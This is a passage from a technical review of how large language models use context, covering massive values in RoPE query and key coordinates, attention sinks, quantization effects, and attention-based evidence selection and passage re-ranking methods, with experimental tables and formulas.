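If the questions came equally from true and false statements, a model that followed the prompt every time would score 50%. The intact models may therefore have been following their context perfectly rather than guessing. An altered model that scored above 50% would then have used some parametric knowledge, as the researchers say. But if most of the questions came from true statements, like the one about New York, a model could beat 50% just by tending to answer "yes" when it can't interpret the prompt. Jin and colleagues do not report how many of the correct answers were "yes" or how often each model answered "yes", which would show whether a default answer explains the result.

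If the altered models relied on what they had learned, they should have scored about as well as on ordinary Cities questions (88.2% for Llama and 81.5% for Qwen). A much lower score would mean that the false claim still influenced them somewhat, or that the longer prompt itself lowered their accuracy.

Li, Chen and Tong found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that highly influential heads contribute to both contextual and parametric knowledge at once, which is also a reason to doubt that the two pass through separate parts of the attention mechanism. Intervening in every head is therefore unlikely to remove one and leave the other intact, which fits the sizeable losses on factual questions.

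### The quantization test

The last piece of evidence comes from quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. A weight stored with 4 bits, for example, can take only 16 levels. Jin and colleagues compared three quantization methods on Llama 3 8B. With AWQ and SmoothQuant, which take special account of large activations, the model kept most of its accuracy on all tasks. With GPTQ, which does not, its scores on the two mathematical tasks fell to about 75% of their original level, while its scores on factual questions held up. The researchers attribute the difference to massive values.

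These methods do much more than protect or neglect massive values, though. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) explains that GPTQ preserves weights more carefully when the model's loss is especially sensitive to them, while AWQ rescales groups of weights according to the activations produced by a sample of text. Both change only the weights, as *AWQ* (2023) also states, so neither rounds the query and key vectors in which massive values occur. They also affect matrices throughout the network, including those in the feed-forward blocks, and a difference between the two methods could come from any of these matrices.

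The gap between the two methods is also small elsewhere. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of storing the weights of Llama 3 8B with 4 bits, using a broad set of tasks with 200 questions each:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No quantization | 0.556 |
| AWQ | 0.548 |
| GPTQ | 0.539 |
| Plain rounding, one scale for every 128 weights | 0.538 |
| Plain rounding, one scale for a whole row of weights | 0.456 |

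Using a separate scale for every 128 weights improved the score by 0.082, about nine times the difference between AWQ and GPTQ, so methods need the same grouping to be compared. GPTQ's results also varied by 4% to 24% depending on the calibration sample, while AWQ's varied by at most 2%, so a single run of GPTQ could score poorly by chance.

The drop in mathematics may have little to do with context. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (2025) has scores for Llama 3 8B after GPTQ with 4 and with 3 bits, and its tests include some that are more clearly about reading:

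| Test | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 44.1% | 17.9% |
| Exam questions without a passage (MMLU) | 60.3% | 52.2% |
| Questions about a passage (RACE) | 40.0% | 39.2% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5% | 69.4% |

Accuracy fell by far the most on math word problems and hardly at all on questions about a passage. Random guessing scores 25% on both RACE and MMLU. The model lost about 5% of its margin over guessing on RACE and 23% on MMLU, which depends mainly on parametric knowledge. If GPTQ harmed the use of context in particular, the loss should have been larger on RACE than on MMLU. A long calculation fails if any step goes wrong, and this alone could make mathematics unusually sensitive to imprecise weights.

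## Why do massive values sit in slowly rotating coordinates, and are they needed?

In models with RoPE, massive values occur mostly in the pairs of query and key coordinates that rotate slowly. Jin and colleagues argue that these pairs are suited to carrying the meaning of words, because position hardly affects them. But slow pairs are just as suitable for lowering the attention scores of all ordinary tokens by a similar amount, which would help a head attend to its sink regardless of the text's content.

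### Fast and slow pairs

In a head with *d* coordinates, RoPE rotates pair *j* by a fixed angle per token:

$$\theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}, \qquad \text{tokens per full turn} = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_j}$$

With 128 coordinates, the pairs run from 0 to 63. Suppose that a query and a key both have length 1 in some pair and point the same way before rotation. If the tokens are *r* places apart, the pair then adds cos(θ*r*) to their dot product:

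| Pair | Turn per token | Tokens per full turn | Adds at distance 1 | At distance 100 | At distance 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 1 radian (57°) | 6.3 | 0.54 | 0.86 | −0.73 |
| 32 (middle) | 0.01 radian (0.57°) | 628 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.67 |
| 63 (slowest) | 0.000115 radian (0.007°) | 54,400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A match in the slowest-rotating pair of coordinates adds nearly as much to the attention score at a distance of 4,000 tokens as it does between adjacent tokens. In the fastest pair, a small change in distance can reverse the effect of a distant match, which adds 0.86 at distance 100 and −0.78 at distance 103.

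A fast pair can single out one nearby position. If all keys are the same in the fastest pair and the query is that key turned back by one step, the pair adds cos(*r* − 1). This is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. It returns almost to 1 six tokens further back, but other fast pairs turn at different speeds, so together they can still favor the previous token. Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B that work much like this. These heads attend to the previous token or the current one, whatever the words are, and rely mainly on the fastest pairs.

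Such heads are exceptions. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of Gemma's queries and keys in each pair of coordinates. In every layer, the slowly rotating pairs had by far the longest vectors, often in a few narrow bands. Value vectors showed no such pattern.

### Does RoPE cause the pattern?

Jin and colleagues conclude, mainly from comparisons, that RoPE causes the bands of massive values. The bands form only in queries and keys, the vectors that RoPE rotates. They appeared in every RoPE model the researchers examined, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which do not use RoPE. The bands also come in two matching clusters, one in each half of a head's coordinates. This fits how many models store the pairs that RoPE rotates, with coordinate *j* paired with coordinate *j* + 64.

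The models differ in much besides RoPE, so the comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive. Counting large coordinates may also miss something in models without RoPE. In such a head, one could apply the same rotation *R* to all queries and keys, mixing all 128 coordinates, and every dot product would stay the same:

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q\cdot k$$

Without RoPE, a strong direction that all keys share could spread over many coordinates, none large enough to count as massive. RoPE removes most of this freedom, because a direction that must stay nearly fixed across positions has to lie in the slowly rotating pairs. That would explain why the bands line up across heads. It also means GPT-2, which doesn't use RoPE, could have an equally strong shared direction without any visible band.

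A controlled experiment in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2025) gives better evidence. Chiang and Yogatama trained a single artificial head to look up the right value among randomly chosen keys, once with RoPE and once without. With RoPE, the head learned small numbers for the fast coordinates, and removing them hardly affected its error. Without RoPE, the coordinates did not differ in this way. They explain that when the target can be at any distance, a fast pair of coordinates can't reliably raise the target's score. The experiment shows why fast coordinates shrink, but not why a few slow ones grow to more than five times the average.

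The encoding also affects which frequencies a small language model uses. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that a transformer with 253 million parameters used only a sparse set of RoPE's frequencies and avoided the highest ones. With an encoding based on polar coordinates, it used a broader set that included the highest.

The massive values come from the model's learned weights, not from applying RoPE while the model runs. Jin and colleagues showed this by finding the bands in queries and keys before the rotation. The bands looked much the same afterwards, as expected, since a rotation cannot change the length of a pair. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 1.5B before and after training. With random initial weights, all pairs contributed about equally to the attention scores. After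 training, most of the contribution came from slowly rotating pairs, and the distribution was nearly the same for general instructions as for mathematical word problems.

### Meaning, or a constant offset?

Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, explains the large slow pairs without reference to meaning. He averaged the queries and keys of each head over all tokens and calculated what pair *i* would add to the dot product at distance *p*:

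$$d_i(p) = \lVert \bar q_i \rVert\, \lVert \bar k_i \rVert \cos(\phi_i + \theta_i\, p)$$

Here φ is the angle between the average query and the average key before rotation. Jonasson calls a pair a rotary offset feature if this contribution stays below its starting value over the whole context length. That is possible only if the pair never completes a turn, so θ must be less than 2π divided by the context length. Llama 2 7B has a context of 4,096 tokens, so the limit is 0.00153 radians per token, and only the 18 slowest of the 64 pairs are below it.

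These 18 pairs, 28% of the total, contained 95% of the cases where the average key was longer than 6, and all of those where it was longer than 9. The results were similar for Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although the three models have quite different designs.

For example, in one head of Phi-1, the largest such pair adds about −35 to the dot product of an average query and key at short distances, or −4.4 after division by √64. Among more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker and the first line break had keys that made this pair's contribution positive, and these two tokens were the head's attention sinks. All else being equal, a token whose score is 4.4 higher than an ordinary token's gets about 80 times as much attention weight.

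The large pair also contributes to the attention scores of ordinary tokens. Its contribution is almost the same for all nearby tokens, so it cancels in the softmax. Further away, it offsets the contributions of the other pairs when those pairs come back into alignment, so distant tokens don't attract attention by accident.

Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, found a similar arrangement in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. Before rotation, a head's keys form one tight cluster and its queries another, and the average dot product between them is negative. The first token's key vector is short, so its score is near zero, which is higher than the typical negative score, and it receives the most attention. On texts longer than those in training, RoPE spreads the clusters until they overlap, and the sink stops working. This may be why the ungated models of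 Qiu and colleagues lost so much accuracy when YaRN changed the rotation speeds.

Barbero and colleagues generally associate slow pairs with meaning, but they suspect that these pairs sometimes contribute to the attention sink too. In Gemma's apostrophe head, the fastest pairs pick out the previous position, and the researchers believe that a band of slow pairs directs attention to the start marker the rest of the time.

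A coordinate can help a head tell a passkey from filler only if its value differs between keys, and massive values can vary around a large average. Suppose a query has −12 at some slow coordinate and two keys have 12 and 11. Their scores then differ by 12/√128 ≈ 1.06, which gives the second key 2.9 times the weight of the first. If the query had −1 there, the second key would get only 9% more weight. The same massive value could therefore both support the sink and make the head more sensitive to differences in content.

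Jin and colleagues' overwriting removes both effects at once. One could separate them by replacing a massive coordinate in ordinary keys with its average over those keys and leaving the sink's key unchanged. This would keep the offset and remove only the variation. If passkey retrieval still worked, the model would need the offset but not the content in the massive values.

### Slow rotation and the training data

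If slow pairs are useful because they barely turn, a model should do just as well when they don't turn at all. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with rotation in only some of the pairs:

| Pairs that rotate | Perplexity on Wiki text | Perplexity on instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
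| Fastest three quarters | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Stopping the rotation of the slowest quarter of pairs did no harm, and the slight improvement on Wiki text is too small to mean much. An unrotated pair can compare content at any distance, but it can also hold a constant offset, so we can't tell from this result what the slow pairs are for.

In very long texts, even the slowest pairs can turn too far. Barbero and colleagues calculate that in a context of 128,000 tokens, a pair that turns by 1/10,000 of a radian per token completes about two turns. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000 instead of 10,000 in the RoPE formula, so its slowest pair makes only about a twentieth of a turn over the same distance.

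Wu and colleagues dispute the division into fast pairs for position and slow pairs for meaning. A slow pair still registers distance, just more coarsely. They measure how well a pair distinguishes distance *r* from distance zero by 1 − cos(θ*r*), which rises until the pair has made half a turn and then falls again. If the relevant information lies up to *W* tokens back, the best speed is the fastest one that does not pass half a turn within that range:

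$$\theta^{*} = \frac{\pi}{W}$$

They tested this with artificial sequences made of blocks. Tokens within a block shared a hidden value, with noise added, and the model always had to predict the token 16 places back. Only the block length varied, from 32 to 2,048 tokens. The longer the blocks were, the more the trained model used slow pairs. The average rotation speed it used was about 3.02 divided by the block length, and the predicted speed was 3.14 divided by the block length. Models trained on mathematical word problems also used slower pairs when the problems required more steps.

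For information that can lie anywhere in Llama 2's 4,096 tokens, the formula gives 0.00077 radians per token, about the speed of pair 50 and within the range where Jonasson found the largest keys. The theory thus offers an explanation that doesn't depend on sinks or meaning for why models favour slow pairs. It does not predict massive values as such, because Wu and colleagues measured each pair's contribution to the scores rather than counting coordinates above a threshold.

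### Taking RoPE out of a trained model

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, showed that a trained model can learn to work without RoPE. Their method, DroPE, removes the rotation from every layer and then briefly continues training on texts of the original length. The model can still get word order from the causal mask. After 20 billion tokens of further training, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long-document tests, compared with 20.0 for the original model and 21.9 for the better of two methods that adjust RoPE's rotation speeds.

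RoPE is still useful early in training. Half-billion-parameter models trained entirely without RoPE learned more slowly, but a model trained without it for only the last 2 billion of 16 billion tokens predicted text as well as the ordinary model.

If RoPE causes massive values and a model needs them to use its context, DroPE poses a puzzle. The small 2026 replication on Llama 2 7B also counted massive values in both versions of the model on ten texts, using Jin and colleagues' threshold:

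| Vectors | With RoPE | After DroPE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,476 | 901 | −39% |
| Keys | 1,497 | 1,332 | −11% |
| Values | 174 | 177 | +1.5% |

Most massive values outlasted the rotation. They may have a use without it, or 20 billion tokens may be too few to unlearn them. There was also no comparison with a model that had the same extra training but kept RoPE, so the extra training itself could account for part of the 39% fall. (By this count, value vectors are not entirely free of massive values either, though they have only about an eighth as many as queries.)

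These are the percentages of correct answers before and after overwriting the largest coordinate in each head:

| Task | Items | With RoPE | After DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 20 | 100 → 0 | 60 → 60 |
| Film reviews | 100 | 44 → 5 | 30 → 15 |
| Cities | 200 | 89.5 → 57.5 | 79 → 88.5 |
| Sports | 100 | 60 → 52 | 73 → 67 |

The passkey results suggest that a model can retrieve a fact from its prompt without the massive values that the ordinary model needs. But the DroPE model found only 12 of 20 passkeys to begin with. With so few items, its true accuracy could be between about 36% and 81%, so the experiment rules out a total collapse but not a moderate loss.

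The film review results are weak evidence, because both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing even before the change. The DroPE model's score then halved. Taken at face value, that counts against the idea that DroPE makes massive values irrelevant to context.

The results on the factual tasks also weaken the claim that parametric knowledge survives overwriting. In the model with RoPE, accuracy above chance fell by about four-fifths on both Sports and Cities. The rise on Cities after DroPE is unexplained, though overwriting might have changed how readily the model answers "yes".

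The DroPE model still relied on its massive values for ordinary prediction. Setting them all to zero raised its perplexity from 1.5 to 23, while doing the same in the model with RoPE raised perplexity from 1.3 to 1,509. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect on either model. The starting perplexities are extremely low, perhaps because the texts included famous passages from books such as *Moby-Dick* that the model had memorised. The size of the increase may therefore differ on new text.

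The experiment covered one pair of models and did not measure attention weights. Overwriting may have destroyed the sink in the model with RoPE but not in the DroPE model. That alone could explain the difference in passkey retrieval, even if massive values held no information about the text in either model.

### Which coordinates does retrieval depend on?

Chiang and Yogatama also tested full-sized models, masking coordinates only in heads that attended strongly to the supplied documents. They gave three models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and measured accuracy:

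| Masked in each selected head | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.1% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| 32 fastest coordinates | 53.4% | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| 16 slowest coordinates | 27.7% | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| 32 slowest coordinates | 15.2% | 36.6% | 0.6% |

In Llama, masking the 16 slowest coordinates hurt accuracy more when the answer was farther from the question. Accuracy was 14% when the answer was in the first document and 52% when it was in the last, next to the question. We would expect this if slow pairs are mainly needed to match distant content. But Qwen scored about 20% in both positions, so distance cannot be the whole explanation there.

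Bayram added the controls that this test lacked. Zeroing 32 slow coordinates caused a loss, and in OLMo 2 7B the damage grew steadily as more were zeroed. Recall of the passphrase was 88.5% with 16 slow coordinates zeroed and 11.5% with 48, but 87% with 48 random coordinates zeroed. Slow coordinates mattered in all five models he tested this way, but the effect was easy to miss when too few retrieval heads were changed. In Mistral 7B, changing 30 of the 97 retrieval heads lowered recall by half a point, and changing all of them lowered it by 69 points.

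The slow coordinates do more than support retrieval. Zeroing 16 of them in the top 30 retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text by 0.9% in OLMo but by 10% in Qwen2.5 7B.

Other heads depend more on faster coordinates. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studied heads that attend to tokens at a fixed distance, a pattern that appears as diagonal lines in a plot of attention weights. Removing the slow frequencies affected these heads less than removing the fast or middle ones.

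Retrieval can also fail because a model doesn't distinguish neighbouring positions well enough, for example when it has to return the item just before or after a target. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) found in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that this was the main weakness in retrieval tasks across 49 long-context settings. In reasoning tasks, the more common problem was that a change in distance reversed which of two tokens received the higher attention score from a query. Strengthening the fast coordinates reduces the first problem but can worsen the second. So although retrieval heads depend on slow coordinates to find a distant passage, a model may still need fast ones to copy the right part of it.

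None of these experiments used the definition of massive values to choose coordinates. Bayram came closest by zeroing the 16 coordinates with the largest query weights in each retrieval head of OLMo 2 7B. Recall stayed at 100%, whereas zeroing the 16 slowest coordinates lowered it to 88.5%. But large weights are not the same as massive values, because the size of a query coordinate also depends on the vector that the weights multiply. A direct test would overwrite the massive coordinates among the slow ones in retrieval heads, then compare the effect with overwriting an equal number of the other slow coordinates. If both lowered recall equally, retrieval would depend on slow rotation rather than on massive values.

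## Do the largest attention weights fall on the passages that answer a question?

The largest attention weights usually fall on a sink, whatever the question. But among the remaining tokens, those in the evidence sentences tend to get more attention, at least in the second half of a model's layers. Several methods use this difference to find the relevant parts of a prompt, and their results show how reliable it is.

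### Scoring sentences by attention

SelfElicit, the method of Liu and colleagues, reads the attention weights when the model is about to produce the first token of its answer. It gives each sentence *i* of the supplied text a score:

$$e_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\ \frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{j\in s_i}\ \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_j^{(\ell,h)}$$

The averages, from right to left, are over the *H* heads of a layer, the tokens of the sentence and a set of layers, usually the last half of the model's layers. SelfElicit keeps every sentence whose score is at least half the highest.

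Suppose the question is "Where does the author of *Grey Harbour* live?" and the model has four layers, so only layers 3 and 4 count. If layer 4 has two heads, and they give sentence C 2% and 14% of their attention, the sentence's average is 8%. With invented numbers for the other sentences, the calculation looks like this:

| Sentence | Tokens | Weight in layer 3 | Weight in layer 4 | Per token, layer 3 | Per token, layer 4 | Score |
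|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. *Grey Harbour* is a novel by Ana Lind. | 10 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 0.40% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| B. It came out in 1974. | 6 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.15% |
| C. Ana Lind lives in Tromsø. | 8 | 4.8% | 8.0% | 0.60% | 1.00% | 0.80% |
| D. Tromsø has a harbour. | 7 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.15% |

The best score is 0.80%, so the threshold is 0.40%. The method keeps A and C, the two sentences that the question needs. All four sentences together get only 10.8% of the attention in layer 3 and 15.9% in layer 4. Most of the remaining attention could go to a sink token at the start of the prompt without affecting the result, because that token is not part of any sentence.

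A sink inside a sentence can still cause an error, especially if the sentence is short, because the score is then an average over fewer tokens. If the full stop of sentence D drew an extra 3.5% of the attention in both layers, D would score 0.65% and the method would keep it. In a sentence of 35 tokens, the same full stop would raise the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues checked the scores on HotpotQA, whose annotators marked the sentences that support each answer. In Llama 3.1, a randomly chosen evidence sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen other sentence about 91% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Two other models reached 85% and 88%. On TriviaQA, the figures were only 69% to 73%. TriviaQA has no such annotations, so the researchers counted every sentence containing a correct answer as evidence, and a model may attend little to repetitions of an answer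 it has already found.

Later layers are better at picking out evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same measure was 59% for the first quarter of the layers, 75% for the second, 92% for the third and 91% for the last.

In all the model families tested, later layers gave more attention to the evidence even when the model went on to answer wrongly. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model overlooked the relevant sentence, since a model can give a sentence high attention and still fail to use it properly.

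### Marking the evidence

Once SelfElicit has chosen its sentences, it puts a marker before and after each one, tells the model that the marked sentences are important, and asks the question again. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA:

| Prompt | Exact match | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.9% | 161 ms |
| With an instruction to think step by step | 60.4% | 163 ms |
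| Whole text marked | 60.7% | 164 ms |
| Model first writes out the evidence, which is then marked | 66.3% | 1,419 ms |
| SelfElicit | 68.5% | 205 ms |

Over four sets of questions, SelfElicit took 264 ms on average, compared with 1,672 ms when the model wrote out the evidence. SelfElicit was also more accurate on HotpotQA, so the attention weights identified the evidence at least as well as the model did by writing it out.

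"Exact match" must be looser here than a strict word-for-word match. Under a strict rule, a model's exact-match score could not exceed its score for overlapping words, but without markers Mistral 7B scored 70% for exact match and 46% for overlap. The researchers probably accepted any response that contained the right answer. Llama's gain doesn't depend on how exact match was defined, because its overlap score also rose, from 57.7% to 69.5%.

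Marking helped most models on most tests. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 71.8% to 75.9% on HotpotQA, but Mistral 7B fell from 61.4% to 60.6% on questions about news articles.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from marking the right sentences. In a separate test of Llama 3.1 8B, exact match was 64.9% when SelfElicit chose sentences using the last half of the layers and 61.9% when it used the first quarter, where attention barely separates evidence from other text. Choosing much better sentences thus added only three points. This test evidently used a different sample of questions, since the same settings scored 68.5% in the main experiment. Marking a few random sentences would show how much the markers and the new instruction contribute by themselves.

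Marking single tokens works less well than marking sentences. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, marking tokens lowered exact match from 59.7% to 57.5%, while marking sentences raised it to 64.0%. Liu and colleagues noticed that a year such as 2002 can be split into the tokens "200" and "2", and that the method sometimes marked only the first.

*Look Twice* (2026) extends the idea to questions about images. It runs the model once to collect attention weights, then marks the relevant sentences and a region of the image before the model answers.

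### Heads that copy a planted sentence

SelfElicit averages over all the heads in a layer, although only a few of them seem to specialise in finding information. The term retrieval head comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They planted a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked about it, so the model had to copy the answer from the prompt. A head gets credit for a token if, while the model writes that token, the head's largest attention weight falls on the same token in the planted sentence. The head's score is

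$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the planted sentence and *g* is the set that the head copied. A head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests on each model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Bayram identified retrieval heads by a similar rule, and those heads depend on slowly rotating coordinates. Training a model further, for chat or for longer texts, mostly leaves its retrieval heads in place.

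This rule counts a planted token only if it gets more attention than every other token, including the sink. A head that gives 40% of its attention to the sink and 30% to the right token scores nothing, even though that token may contribute far more to the head's output than the sink does.

When the model quoted the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place, whereas when it made something up, they attended mainly to the first token. This fits the no-operation account of sinks, since a retrieval head that finds no match has nothing to add. Heavy attention to the sink in a retrieval head may therefore be a sign that the head found no match.

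The strongest retrieval heads work on almost any text. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 of them were active in every test, while weaker ones responded only to certain words or contexts. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) argues against using one fixed set of heads because the most useful heads can differ from question to question.

### From copying to relevance

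A head can find a relevant passage without helping to copy its words, for example when the answer is a paraphrase. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measure how much attention goes from the question to the passage that holds the evidence, known as the gold passage:

$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\ \sum_{j\in \text{gold}} \alpha^{h}_{tj}$$

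Here *q* is the set of tokens in the question. If a question had two tokens, and a head put 20% of the first token's attention and 40% of the second's on the gold passage, the head's score would be 0.30. The question has to come after the passages in the prompt, because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones.

Zhang and colleagues averaged this score over 70 or 128 labelled examples and, in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, kept the 16 highest-scoring heads, or 1% to 2% of the total. These are largely different from the heads that copy. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 for copying.

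To search a long text, they split it into passages and ranked these by the attention they received from the question in the chosen heads. The next table shows how many of the relevant passages ranked near the top on LongMemEval, which asks about long chat histories:

| Heads used for ranking | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| All heads | 73.2% | 67.1% |
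| 16 copying heads | 81.5% | 70.7% |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6% | 83.2% |

The improvement over copying heads came partly from the new scoring rule and partly from more realistic examples. When Zhang and colleagues applied the query-focused score to the planted-sentence test, the heads it selected reached 79.7% in Qwen and 83.4% in Llama. The scoring rule alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the improvement in Qwen and just under half in Llama.

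The ranking was also better than that of Stella, a specialised search model. Llama 3.1 8B's top ten passages included 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 77.6% for Stella. The language model's answers improved by more than 10% when it received only the top passages instead of the whole history.

Small models seem to find evidence much better than they use it. On CLIPPER, a test of claims about whole books, Llama 3.2 3B placed 94.6% of the relevant chapters among its top five, close to Llama 3.1 70B's 98.2%. But when each model judged the claims from its own top five chapters, the 3B model scored 24.4% and the 70B model scored 74.1%.

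The same approach can re-rank the results of a search engine. BEIR is a collection of search tasks scored with nDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the top ten results are ordered. Re-ranking with the query-focused heads of Llama 3.1 8B raised a keyword search's score from 38.4 to 49.7. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 50.1 with this approach. It reached 51.9 by writing out rankings of small groups of passages, but that took more than 200 rounds of text generation per search.

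### Attention that doesn't depend on the question

Before anyone selected heads for this purpose, Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, ranked documents by the attention from the question summed over all heads and layers. That sum includes every head that rests on a sink, and every full stop that draws attention whatever the question is. To remove this background, they ran the model a second time with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracted the result for each token:

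$$s_{ij} = s_{ij}(\text{question}) - s_{ij}(\text{N/A})$$

If a full stop gets 5.0 with both the question and "N/A", subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0. A name that gets 0.3 with the question and 0.1 with "N/A" is left with 0.2, so it now counts for more than the full stop. In the "N/A" run, punctuation, titles and names got extra attention, as did the documents at the beginning and end of the prompt.

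Subtraction cannot completely remove a sink whose strength depends on the question. When heads attend to a match, they attend less to the sink, so a full stop may get 5.0 with "N/A" and only 4.0 with the real question. The resulting −1.0 would lower the score of the document containing the full stop, even if the match was in that document. This may be why the method also needs a filter, which drops tokens whose scores are more than two standard deviations below the document's average.

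If every token receives equal attention, a document twice as long gets twice the total. Chen and colleagues write that their sum avoids favouring long documents because each question token's weights add up to 1, but that doesn't remove the effect of length. Subtracting the scores from the "N/A" run probably corrects most of it, because a long document also gets more attention in that run.

They measured the effect of each step with Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns give nDCG@10 for checking scientific claims and answering questions about finance. The other two give the percentage of relevant documents in the top five for MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several documents.

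| Method | SciFact | FiQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1 | 38.1 | 55.9 | 72.6 |
| Without subtraction | 71.3 | 28.8 | 52.1 | 64.4 |
| Attention from the last question token only | 68.2 | 24.4 | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| Neither step | 60.9 | 20.1 | 41.1 | 50.3 |

Subtraction helped in every case, but the raw attention weights were useful without it. When summed over the whole question, they ranked passages better than the keyword search that supplied the candidates, which scored 67.9 on SciFact and 23.6 on FiQA.

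The method also has an advantage over word matching. For the false claim that Krzysztof Kieslowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*, it gave the top rank to the passage that names the real director, George A. Romero. Keyword search ranked that passage 11th and put a passage about a Kieslowski film first.

Selecting heads also reduces the influence of sinks, because a head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink has little left for any passage and gets a low query-focused score. Even in the selected heads, though, the sink's share can vary between questions. Suppose three passages score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04 when the sink takes 60% of the attention. If the sink took 90% for another question, comparable passages might score 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. The order is the same, but the differences are only a quarter as large, which is a problem when training a model on these scores.

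Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, mention sensitivity to sinks as one reason to rescale the scores for each question:

$$\tilde s_i = 8 \times \frac{s_i - \min(s)}{\max(s) - \min(s)}$$

Both sets of scores in the example then become 8, 3 and 0.

### Training heads to rank

Li, Li and colleagues used these rescaled scores to train Qwen3 4B to rank passages with 16 of its heads. They call the result QRRanker. For comparison, they trained a conventional re-ranker of the same size on the same data. The table gives the percentage of relevant passages in the top three:

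| Test | Selected heads, untrained | QRRanker | Conventional re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 63.1% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
| HotpotQA | 90.2% | 95.1% | 89.4% |
| Questions about books (NarrativeQA) | 24.3% | 29.1% | 25.8% |
| Questions about detective stories | 23.7% | 32.2% | 29.7% |

The untrained heads are the better evidence about ordinary models. On the two tests that draw on Wikipedia, they did slightly better than a model trained for ranking, so their attention must track relevance closely. They did worse on stories, where the relevant passage may share few words with the question.

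A head that performs well after training may not be one that an ordinary model uses to find evidence, because training can evidently turn many different heads into retrieval heads. Li, Li and colleagues also trained heads from layers 17 to 24, few of which were in the original selection, and these ranked almost as well on NarrativeQA (28.2% compared with 28.9%).

Training seems more necessary for spoken questions. In *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter speech model, to find evidence in written passages for spoken questions. At first, the model spread its attention across relevant and irrelevant passages alike. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, only 34% of the passages it selected were evidence. After they trained it to write out only the evidence, 88% of the selected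 passages were.

A second model then answered the question with those passages marked. The trained selector chose passages much better, but the answers improved only slightly. GPT-4o Audio's exact match on SQuAD was 88.5% without markers, 86.9% with markers from the untrained selector and 88.9% with markers from the trained one. The largest gain was 4.4 points, for another model on MuSiQue. The trained selector took 238 ms, while systems that first transcribe the question and then rank the passages took 405 to 625 ms.

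### Distractors

A passage that resembles the evidence can attract as much attention as the evidence itself. The query-focused score doesn't detect this, because it measures only attention to the gold passage. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a head can give the gold passage more attention than another head does and still be worse at ranking.

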